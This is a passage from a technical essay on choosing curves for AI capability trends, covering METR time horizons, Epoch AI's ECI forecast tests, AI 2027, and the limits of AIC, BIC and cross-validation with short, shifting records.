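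The linear curve has matched later evidence well. Its doubling time is 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1). Opus 4.5's horizon on the enlarged task set was 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. At that doubling rate, the horizon would reach about 36 hours a year later, close to the reported working week. This agreement doesn't rule out the quadratic or the power law, because both would have differed only slightly from the line after one year.

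The crossing dates appear to be based on a month of about 720 hours, counting day and night, instead of 167 working hours. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months from Opus 4.5's level, it would reach 167 hours by about September 2027, a year before the linear curve's date in the table.

The dates also depend on whether the forecaster wants 80% success instead of 50%, and on how that 80% is defined. It can mean the chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or the average over all tasks of that length, some of which are much harder. According to the post, the choice of definition shifts the dates by at most about a year. That is roughly true for the quadratic and the power law, but in the post's own figures the linear curve reaches each threshold 20 months later under the stricter definition. The delay is shorter for the other two curves because they grow faster.

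The post also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior, so the estimated date mostly reflects what was assumed before the fit. The same happened with the decay rate of the main carbon pool at Tarlee and Brigalow.

Even the evidence on whether the time horizon grows faster or slower than exponentially depends on which curves the analyst allows. The power law allows either, and its posterior does not support slower-than-exponential growth. But the saturating curve, which levels off, scores about as well as the power law.

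### Hyperbolas and a comparison with people

A horizon that becomes infinite on a finite date follows a hyperbola:

h = A/(t_c − t)^m

where t_c is the date of the singularity, the point at which the formula gives an infinite horizon. Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this eventually. Suppose that an AI model could do every task that human experts can, however long, with at least 50% success. Its 50% horizon would be infinite, so if anyone ever builds such a model, the trend must at some point have grown faster than an exponential.

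That argument concerns the distant end of the trend, and attempts so far to find a hyperbola in the data have been fragile. One forum analysis reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's horizons better than an exponential did. A reader then found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the original scale. The same mismatch affected the comparison between the sigmoid and the exponential. With both curves fitted in the same way, the exponential had the smaller error, 0.107 against 0.141, and the author accepted the correction.

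The corrected exponential also doubles about every four and a half months instead of every seven. Fitting on the original scale gives nearly all the weight to the latest models, so the choice of scale can change the estimated growth rate as well as the ranking of the curves.

A more elaborate argument for a hyperbola redefines the horizon. METR's success curves fall with task length for people as well as for AI models. Another forum analysis therefore defined an AI model's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. An AI model is more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. If log₂ of the task length is x, and the log odds of success are α + βx for the AI model and α_h + β_h x for people, the curves cross at

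x = (α_h − α)/(β − β_h)

For GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, this gives about four and a half hours. The crossing point becomes infinite when the AI model's slope matches the human slope, which could happen on a finite date. Under the same formula, METR's usual 50% horizon becomes infinite only if the slope falls to zero, which would mean that longer tasks are no harder than short ones.

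The analyst compared the curves by AICc, which was lower for a hyperbola on the human-relative horizon and for an exponential on METR's 50% horizon. The hyperbola has three parameters and the exponential two. With a dozen AI models, and with the error variance counted as an extra parameter for each curve, the hyperbola has to cut the squared error by about a third to get the lower AICc. It did so only after the analyst left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the analyst warned that the result was sensitive to such choices.

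There are stronger objections to the measure itself. Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40 and humans had a slope of about −0.38, which gave the model a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years. The analyst did not take this figure literally. METR considers its human success rates unreliable because people had little incentive to persist with long tasks. If people with better incentives would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon falls to 36 minutes.

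The fitted slopes of AI models are also noisy, and a critic of the analysis found no consistent trend in them before Opus 4.5. The fits apparently still included METR's mistaken penalty, which pulled slopes toward zero. A formula that divides by the small difference between two such slopes cannot support a forecast of when AI models will overtake people, regardless of the AICc of the curve fitted to its results.

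### AI 2027's accelerating path

The best-known superexponential forecast is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. It forecasts that by 2027, AI models will complete tasks that would take people years. Growth is superexponential if, for example, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. The table shows an invented example in which the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

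| Months from the start | Growth with constant doublings | Growth with shortening doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 415 times |
| 36 | 512 times | 3.8 million times |
| 40 | 1,024 times | Infinite |

After a year the two paths differ by about 30%, much less than the uncertainty in a single leading AI model's time horizon. A forecaster would need nearly two years of data to see the difference clearly, and by then more than half the time to the singularity would have passed.

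The *AI 2027* path was too fast at first. A graph of its superexponential curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR measured 42 minutes, roughly a sixth of that, for its leading model at about that time, apparently Opus 4.5. One of the forecasters had already explained that the graph simplified their model, and that when GPT-5 came out, the data were still consistent with trajectories from the full model that led to very capable AI coders in 2027.

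Later figures are closer, though less direct. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR-style 80% horizons for recent models from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. In its comparisons, the *AI 2027* path is about three times as high as those estimates, which amounts to a delay of about six months if horizons double about every four months. But converting ECI scores to horizons this long requires extrapolation, because METR's earlier tasks could not measure them.

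Naam's main criticism is that both figures are far too high for real work. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. For September 2026, his estimate from ECI is 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also says OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

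These comparisons are good evidence that a benchmark horizon does not carry over directly to messier research tasks. They are weaker evidence about the shape of METR's trend. If the horizons on the two kinds of task differed by a constant ratio, the doubling time would be the same for both, and four months is too short to establish a separate growth rate for internal work.

The same scenario seems to underestimate the speed of AI research. METR found that Anthropic's AI models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing part of the research. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and puts it several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

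AI that speeds up its own development is the most plausible mechanism for continued superexponential growth, and METR's estimate is the most direct evidence for it so far. The time horizon shows a smaller change than that estimate. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 135 days in 2025, so growth is about 1.2 times as fast. Both figures can be right, because METR's estimate covers one company and uses ECI. But METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 changed the doubling time by at least as much.

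## Epoch AI's forecast test of eight curves on four capability measures

In most disputes over the time-horizon curve, analysts scored each formula on the data they had used to fit it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead tested how well eight curves forecast four measures of ability. The paper's method is the closest in AI to that of the soil study at Tarlee and Brigalow, since both used leave-future-out cross-validation on short records.

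### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark can rank AI models only while they pass some of it and fail the rest. AI models improve so quickly that most benchmarks are useful for only a short time, too short to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI with funding from Google DeepMind, joins many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that each AI model has a single ability θ, and that each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope a:

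expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, an AI model with an ability of 130 would score 12%, one with 150 would score 50%, and one with 170 would score 88%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores, without using release dates. Those scores initially covered about 200 AI models and about 40 benchmarks. Two AI models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

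The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version that Epoch AI keeps up to date. The formula determines only relative abilities, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

The S-shaped formula partly determines whether progress on the index looks straight or bent, because a different formula would space the same AI models differently. A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index with IQ, where 15 points need not mean the same gain at every level. It adds that people design benchmarks in response to the latest AI models, so an acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may come from a shared flaw in measurement.

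### The eight curves

Epoch AI tested the curves on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. In the formulas below, y is the measure and t is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | 2 |
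| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise line | A single line or two joined segments, whichever has the lower BIC | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4 |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

For the time horizon measure, y is the logarithm of the time horizon, so the single line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows much faster than that. Epoch AI restricted the last five curves so that their growth could not slow down.

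Epoch AI fitted each curve to at least four or five points before forecasting with it. It measured the curve's errors on the next release and on all releases in the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main score in advance, so it could not later choose the horizon with the most favourable result. The score is the root mean square error, which, unlike ELPD, does not account for a forecast's stated uncertainty.

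Epoch AI repeated the test on four versions of each data set. One kept only AI models that beat every earlier release. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record into daily values so that a run of frequent releases would not look like faster progress. One of these drew straight lines between record-setting releases.

Finally, Epoch AI checked how easily the ranking changed. It dropped each observation in turn, or each block of 10% of the days, and counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. With fewer than 20 observations, one influential AI model is enough to add a curve to that group. The check therefore produces ties easily, which is sensible with so little data, though Epoch AI calls it approximate and not a formal test.

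### What the forecasts favoured

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. The reasoning split did best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

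A single line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML. The benchmark gives AI models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. The result is also weak evidence against an acceleration, because the WeirdML record has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and its first forecast dates from January 2025, after they had arrived.

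The forecasts overlap heavily, so there are far fewer independent tests than refits. The table counts the complete, non-overlapping six-month periods that fit between the first forecast and the report's publication on 16 April 2026.

| Measure | First forecast | Separate six-month periods |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | January 2024 | 4 |
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 |
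| WeirdML | January 2025 | 2 |

The four measures are also not independent. They cover the same months and many of the same AI models, and the ECI and the mathematics index both draw on Epoch AI's benchmark results.

A small version of the test shows how close the leading curves are. The forecasts below are new calculations from the published ECI scores of record-setting AI models only, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Each forecast is for about six months ahead.

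| Forecast made | Target | Actual ECI | Single line | Quadratic | Line through reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | June 2025 | 147.5 | 139.1 | 149.0 | 153.7 |
| June 2025 | December 2025 | 155.1 | 148.5 | 160.0 | 155.5 |
| December 2025 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 156.6 | 166.1 | 160.7 |
| Root mean square error | | | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The single line's forecasts were too low every time, by 6 to 8 points, or about half a year of progress. The quadratic and the reasoning line had almost the same error, although the quadratic's forecasts were always too high. This matches Epoch AI's finding of clear acceleration whose shape is uncertain.

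Even the tie depends on one old score, GPT-3.5's. Without it, the quadratic's error rises from 3.6 to 9.7 and the single line's falls from 7.0 to 4.7, while the reasoning line is unaffected. The data then begin with a year in which almost no model improved on GPT-4, and a quadratic fitted to a flat start and a steep finish climbs much too fast. Few benchmark results exist for models as old as GPT-3.5, and the interval around its score of 119 runs from 104 to 122.

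### A split that needed outside knowledge

Seven of the eight curves use only dates and scores. The eighth, the reasoning split, also uses information about how companies trained each AI model. This is an advantage because a forecaster who knows that the training method has changed has a reason to discount older data. In the records-only version of the ECI, no non-reasoning model set a record after September 2024, so the split amounts to ignoring the earlier data and fitting a line to the rest.

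The label "reasoning model" is imprecise. Epoch AI points out that within a few months companies also expanded reinforcement learning and spent more computation on each answer, so comparing reasoning models with other models cannot show which change mattered. In its later analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI counted every AI model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model.

Choosing this split after seeing the data biases the test in its favour. Before the April report, Epoch AI had analysed ECI scores up to December 2025, found an acceleration, and noted that it roughly coincided with reasoning models. It then tested the split on largely the same scores. Refitting a curve at each step keeps future data out of its constants, but the analyst can still use hindsight to choose the formula.

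Nobody could have proposed this curve in June 2024, when the ECI forecasts begin, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September. Epoch AI does not explain how it made forecasts with the split before then. Fitting the reasoning line requires at least two record-setting reasoning models, and the second, o1, came out in December 2024, so the line could have been tested on two separate six-month periods before publication, rather than three. Its first forecast in the table, based on only two models, was 6 points too high.

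The bias probably does not explain the whole result. The June 2026 score in the table belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out after the report, so it could not have influenced the choice of curves. The reasoning line missed it by 1.8 points, the quadratic by 3.6 and the single line by 5.8. This is only one observation, but it is the cleanest available. The split still does not help predict the next change in training methods. A forecaster would have to notice that change when it happened, then wait for several new AI models before a new line became reliable.

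### When the trend changed

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a date when the growth rate of ECI scores changed. It used 17 record-setting AI models from December 2021 to November 2025 and, for each of 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two line segments that had to meet at the break. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 ECI points a year before it and 15.5 after.

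Epoch AI compared only a single line and the two segments, leaving smooth acceleration for later work, but its published scores are enough to add a quadratic. In the table, the quadratic's AIC and BIC values and the whole AICc column were calculated for this report. The AICc values include the error variance in the parameter count.

| Curve | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 48.8 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
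| Quadratic | 46.1 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| Two joined segments | 43.6 | 47.0 | 51.1 |

The two segments beat the single line by 5.2 units of AIC, which Epoch AI converts to an evidence ratio of 13.5. With the correction for small samples, the lead shrinks to 1.6 units, a ratio of about 2, and the quadratic is only 0.4 units behind the two segments. Even the corrected scores favor the two segments too much, because a search over 5,000 dates gives a curve more freedom than one ordinary parameter.

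Epoch AI also resampled the 17 AI models 2,000 times, and the two segments won on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. These percentages are probably too high, because a resample of 17 contains only about 11 different AI models on average. AIC and BIC still treat these as 17 observations, so they penalize extra parameters too little.

Later scores provide better evidence of acceleration than the criteria do. When the curves are extended to June 2026, the single line predicts a score of 156.9, the two segments 162.9 and the quadratic 163.4. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The single line's prediction is 5.6 points too low, but the other two are both within a point, so the score doesn't show whether the trend broke suddenly or bent gradually.

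The date of the break is even less certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before the first reasoning models. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because requiring the two segments to meet can make the estimated date too early. If ability jumped in September 2024, two joined segments could not reproduce the jump, so the steeper one would have to begin earlier. Epoch AI's latest separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are 4.7 points apart in September 2024. The lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backward, seven months before the first reasoning model.

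Estimates of when growth in the time horizon sped up also differ. Epoch AI put the break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. A forum analysis put it in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. Another, which repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the AI models, mostly put it between the start of 2023 and May 2024. Progress sped up around 2024, but these fits cannot date the change closely enough to identify its cause.

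### The ECI since September 2024

Epoch AI updated its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models with data from 1 September 2026. The highest score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

The ratio of more than two depends heavily on 2023. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March of that year, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Without GPT-4, a line through the other nine record-setting non-reasoning models has a slope of 10.8 points a year, and the reasoning models' rate is only 1.3 times as high. Adding GPT-3.5 brings the non-reasoning rate back to about 6 points a year. The jump in September 2024 is more robust, since it is nearly 5 points with or without GPT-4. Epoch AI's stability check would not have revealed the slope's sensitivity to GPT-4, because it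 tested whether the best curve changed, not whether its slope did.

The trend gives an ECI of 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The trend has held up so far. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not in the September data, scored 166. The trend line reaches 166 in late September 2026. This comparison is accurate to about one point, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, moved from 161 to 162 between the two analyses.

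A model's single ECI score hides differences between skills. On separate scales for each skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, although its overall score of 164 is lower than GPT-6 Astra's. A straight trend in the index is also weak evidence of how well models do ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead the ECI.

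### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Public scores cover only the AI models that companies have released, and they don't explain why those models improved. METR obtained some of this missing information for its November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's AI models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on training computation, staffing and the scores of unreleased AI models.

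The main published evidence is another trend comparison, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. Growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis matters at least as much as the sampling error. With AI models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

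Epoch AI's public scores give the same ratio of 1.4. Scores rose by 12.7 points a year across the seven record-setting reasoning models up to October 2025, and by 17.4 points a year across the six from November 2025 to June 2026. But 13 models are too few to establish a second acceleration. Two separate lines and a single line have nearly the same AIC, and the single line's AICc is better by 5.5 units.

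Evidence of faster growth among Anthropic's models alone depends heavily on one release, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's public ECI scores rose by about 15 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, slightly faster than the earlier rate of 13 points a year. Twelve days later, Claude Fable 5 scored nearly 5 points higher. As with the first reasoning models, this could reflect a change in slope or a jump in level.

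Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public AI models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger model line, with no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased AI models rule that out, because they continue above the old trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to allow time for Mythos to help with research, gave a slope 1.69 times as steep. Including a jump therefore lowers the estimated acceleration, but the fits still show some.

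METR also used evidence that curve fitting can't provide. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The same kind of outside knowledge helped the reasoning split, and it may help forecasters more than another formula would.

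But outsiders can't check a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The record ECI score among public AI models is not yet rising twice as fast as it did before October 2025. At double that earlier rate, or 25 points a year, the record would have risen from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026 to about 168 by the start of September. No AI model in the September data scored above 162.5, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 166. When Epoch AI simulated a single, sudden doubling of the pace, it could reliably detect the change within two to three months. A gradual acceleration, or one confined to a single company's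 unreleased AI models, would take longer to appear in the ECI.

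## Which assumptions of the criteria hold for AI trend data

Epoch AI could notice a change of pace within months because it keeps comparing its trend with new scores. An information criterion calculated from old scores has no such check, so its ranking is only as reliable as its assumptions. The table compares six assumptions across the soil records and the AI data. METR's success curves, which relate an AI model's success rate to task length, have their own column because they meet far more of the assumptions than the trends built on them do.

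| Assumption | Soil, one year ahead | Scaling laws | METR's success curves | AI capability trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data resemble the old | Mostly, since similar stocks and crops recur | No, but a laboratory can train a larger model | Yes, except near the longest tasks | No, every forecast date is new |
| Errors are independent | Partly, since fields share weather | Mostly, if each run is trained separately | Between task families, not within them | No |
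| Enough data for the parameters | No | Yes for five parameters, doubtful for twenty | Yes, with a shared slope | Barely for a line |
| Parameters are identifiable | Often not | Only weakly for the loss floor | Mostly | Not for break dates or ceilings |
| The process stays the same | Mostly, and models include changes in crops | Within one training method | Yes, for a finished AI model | No |
| Outside knowledge limits the candidates | Strongly | Somewhat | Somewhat | Very little |

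Small samples and shared errors make a ranking of models less certain. Predicting for new dates and changes in the underlying process are more serious problems, because even a ranking we are sure of may then be irrelevant to the forecast.

### Dates outside the measured range

The soil models predict next year's carbon from this year's stock and the carbon that plants add, not from the calendar date. Both inputs usually stay within the range of earlier years, so a one-year soil forecast is closer to interpolation than it looks, unless the farmer does something new. In most capability trends, the date is the only explanatory variable, so any forecast of the future falls outside the range of the data.

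AIC is designed to favor models that are accurate at the dates already measured. Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, show that, in linear regression, AIC agrees in large samples with a criterion based on a model's average squared error at the measured values of the explanatory variable. In trend data that variable is the date, so the average gives each measured date the same weight and doesn't include future dates.

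Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the explanatory variable has a different distribution in the new data but its relationship to the outcome stays the same. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed a correction called importance weighting, which multiplies each old observation's log likelihood by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

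Here p_old and p_new are the densities of the explanatory variable in the old and new data. The weights help when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. For example, if the true trend bends, they make a straight line fit best where the new data will be. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes two extensions. One raises the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1, which makes the fit more stable, and the other applies the weights to cross-validation scores.

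Suppose an analyst has eleven measurements at evenly spaced dates from −1 to 1 and cares only about dates between 0.5 and 1. The last three measurements get a weight of 4 and the others get 0, so the analyst fits the curve to three points. If the forecast is for date 3 instead, all eleven weights are zero. Raising the weights to a power λ to soften them does not help, because zero to any positive power is still zero, and setting λ to 0 removes the weighting.

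The analyst could avoid exact zeros by assuming bell-shaped distributions of dates, which are positive everywhere. If the new dates are centred on 3 and have the same spread as the old ones, each measurement gets 4.5 times the weight of the one before. The last measurement then has 78% of the total weight, and the eleven together are equivalent to about 1.6 equally weighted measurements, which is too few to determine a line. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a single observation can dominate such a weighted fit.

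The underlying requirement is that old data exist wherever new data can occur. Otherwise, according to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), it may be impossible to estimate the error on new data consistently without further assumptions. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, extend importance weighting to new data that lie partly or mostly outside the old range, but they need validation data from the part outside that range. Getting such data requires training larger models in the case of a scaling law, and waiting for later results in the case of a capability trend.

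Importance weighting could be useful for METR's success curves, because the measured task lengths include the ones that matter. Giving more weight in cross-validation to tasks of 8 hours or longer would make the scores more relevant to a strong AI model's time horizon, but the scores would then depend on about 31 tasks.

### A bend too small for AIC to keep

The eleven measurements also show how costly a forecast outside the range can be. Suppose they have independent errors with a known standard deviation σ, and the forecast is for date 3, one full record length after the last measurement. The squared dates sum to 4.4 and average 0.4, and the squares of (x² − 0.4) sum to 1.373. This gives

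standard error of the line at 3 = σ√(1/11 + 3²/4.4) = 1.46σ

standard error of the curvature = σ/√1.373 = 0.853σ

effect at 3 of a curvature of one standard error = 0.853σ × (3² − 0.4) = 7.34σ

standard error of the quadratic at 3 = σ√(1.46² + 7.34²) = 7.48σ

AIC drops the curvature term if the estimated curvature is less than √2 (about 1.41) standard errors from zero. If the true curvature is one standard error, AIC selects the line in about 65% of records. The analyst then reports a standard error of 1.5σ for a forecast that is off by 7.3σ on average.

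Time horizon measurements typically differ from the straight-line trend by a factor of about 1.5. If that factor is σ on the logarithmic scale, a bend that AIC would usually discard changes the forecast by a factor of about 20.

Switching to the quadratic does not solve the problem. When the true curvature equals one standard error, the line and the quadratic have the same expected squared error, the line because of bias and the quadratic because of noise. The table shows the typical (root mean square) forecast error, in units of σ, for four true curvatures.

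| True curvature, in standard errors | Line | Quadratic | Whichever AIC selects | Equal average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

Choosing by AIC does worse than always using the quadratic in the last three rows. It does better when the trend is straight or nearly straight, but its typical error is still almost four times that of the line, because in 16% of records it selects a quadratic that fits noise.

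### Errors shared by several AI models

When AI models are tested on the same tasks, their errors are related. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, notes that only 14 tasks in METR's original set took people between 1 and 4 hours, the range of that year's leading time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the 1- to 2-hour tasks but on none of the 2- to 4-hour tasks. According to the post, there were only six 2- to 4-hour tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests.

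The 14 tasks span two doublings of length, or about seven tasks per doubling. Solving one more task therefore raises a model's horizon by about 10%, and solving five more that are related raises it by more than 60%. Every model that reaches this range is tested on the same tasks, so if they are unusually easy for AI, several successive models will lie above the trend.

Errors shared by neighbouring models can look like a bend in the trend. If successive errors in the eleven-point record have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the true standard error of the curvature is about 1.5 times the value from an ordinary fit. An analyst who estimates σ from the data and chooses by AIC would then find curvature in roughly four out of ten records of a straight trend, compared with one in four if the errors were independent.

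The post also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic success curve. A METR employee replied that many other curves give the same trend, and a reader who used local averages found a similar trend with wider intervals. Both are good evidence of roughly exponential growth over the whole record, but weaker evidence of a gentle bend, because every analysis used the same tasks.

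Two AI models built on the same base model share its strengths and weaknesses, so they are less informative than two unrelated ones. Sivula and colleagues expect that when cross-validation scores whole groups of observations together, the reliability of the comparison depends on the number of groups. METR has 79 task families to leave out when it compares success curves, but a trend has at most about two dozen AI models, and fewer independent groups.

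Record-setting models are also a biased sample, because a model sets a record partly by being better and partly by having a lucky score. If two equally capable models come out together and their scores have independent errors, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. With ten such models, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. If the number of competing releases grew from two to ten over the period covered by the data, the trend would include about one standard error of false progress. If that growth came late in the period, progress would appear to accelerate.

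According to the post, METR tests new models when it expects them to advance the frontier. Choosing models before their scores are known avoids most of this bias, but fitting the trend only to models that turned out to set records reintroduces the bias.

### Observations per parameter

Even with ideal errors, AICc is exact only for curves that are linear in their coefficients. Of the eight curves Epoch AI tested, the single line and the line split by reasoning meet this condition, but the power law, exponential, hyperbola and piecewise line do not.

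The quadratic and the log-augmented line would meet the criteria's assumptions, but Epoch AI constrained both models so that growth could not slow down. If the true trend is straight, a coefficient that cannot be negative is estimated as zero in half of all records. It therefore causes only half as much over-fitting, and AIC's penalty for it should be 1 instead of 2. Epoch AI avoided this problem by comparing forecasts.

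Cross-validation doesn't use a penalty formula, but it still needs enough data. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, found that their fast approximation to leave-one-out scores was poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. If the error variance counts as a parameter, the minimum is 15 observations for a line, 20 for a quadratic and 25 for two joined segments. Epoch AI's search for a break used 17 AI models. The 240 runs in the Chinchilla refit are ample for a law with five parameters, but Everett and Qiu had only about four losses per parameter for their larger formulas.

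Calculating the scores exactly removes the approximation error but not the noise in them. Sivula and colleagues also tested ten-fold cross-validation and found that it behaved much like leave-one-out, so changing the number of folds does not remove the noise either.

### Break dates and terms that resemble each other

If the true trend is straight and an analyst fits two joined segments, the true change in slope is zero. The date of the change then has no effect on the curve, so no amount of data can determine it. The fit will put the break wherever the noise most resembles a bend.

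AIC adds a penalty of 4 for the two extra parameters, the change in slope and its date. For the eleven-point record, a rough calculation shows that a penalty of about 5 would offset the over-fitting. With a penalty of 4, the analyst would find a false break in about 18% of records, compared with 14% for two ordinary parameters. This error is fairly small, but it becomes large if the analyst searches for the date and then treats it as known. The penalty is then only 2, and the analyst would find a false break in roughly 40% of records.

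Two segments that need not meet are more flexible still, because moving the break past one observation can change the fit abruptly.

BIC errs in the opposite direction. Its penalty of ln n per parameter assumes that the data narrow the range of every parameter as n grows. When there is no break, the data never narrow the range of possible break dates, so the ln n for the date is unwarranted. With Epoch AI's 17 models, this makes the penalty 2.8 units too large.

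Sums of similar terms have the same problem. In the sum

A/x^α + B/x^β

the data determine only A + B if the two exponents are equal, and they say nothing about β if B is zero. The Chinchilla law comes close to this when every training run has the same number of tokens per parameter. Its two terms are then both power laws in model size, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated almost equal exponents for them. Training runs with different ratios separate the terms. Two soil-carbon pools with nearly equal decay rates are equally hard to tell apart from measurements of total carbon.

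Sumio Watanabe, who introduced WAIC, developed a theory for such models. It replaces the parameter count in BIC with a quantity that depends on the model's geometry:

−2 ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ −2 ln L + 2λ ln n

The learning coefficient λ equals k/2 when the data can determine all k parameters, and is smaller when some are redundant. (It is unrelated to the λ used for softening importance weights.) For two joined segments fitted to a straight trend, 2λ is 4, while BIC counts five parameters. For the sum of two power laws when one would be enough, 2λ is 2.5, while BIC counts four parameters, leaving aside the floor and the error variance. The second power law should then add only 0.5 ln n to the penalty, but BIC adds 2 ln n and so rejects it too readily.

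Watanabe also showed that WAIC and Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation agree in large samples even for these models. Both methods are therefore safer than AIC or BIC when parameters are redundant and data are plentiful. But the theory covers only new data from the same distribution as the data used to fit the model.

### A process that changes

Soil microbes decomposed straw in much the same way in 1997 as in 1978. A farmer can change crops, but the soil models include the crops. In AI, the process behind the trend has changed, because reasoning models have arrived and AI now does part of the research. METR has also changed the tasks it uses to measure ability. A curve of ability against date includes none of these changes.

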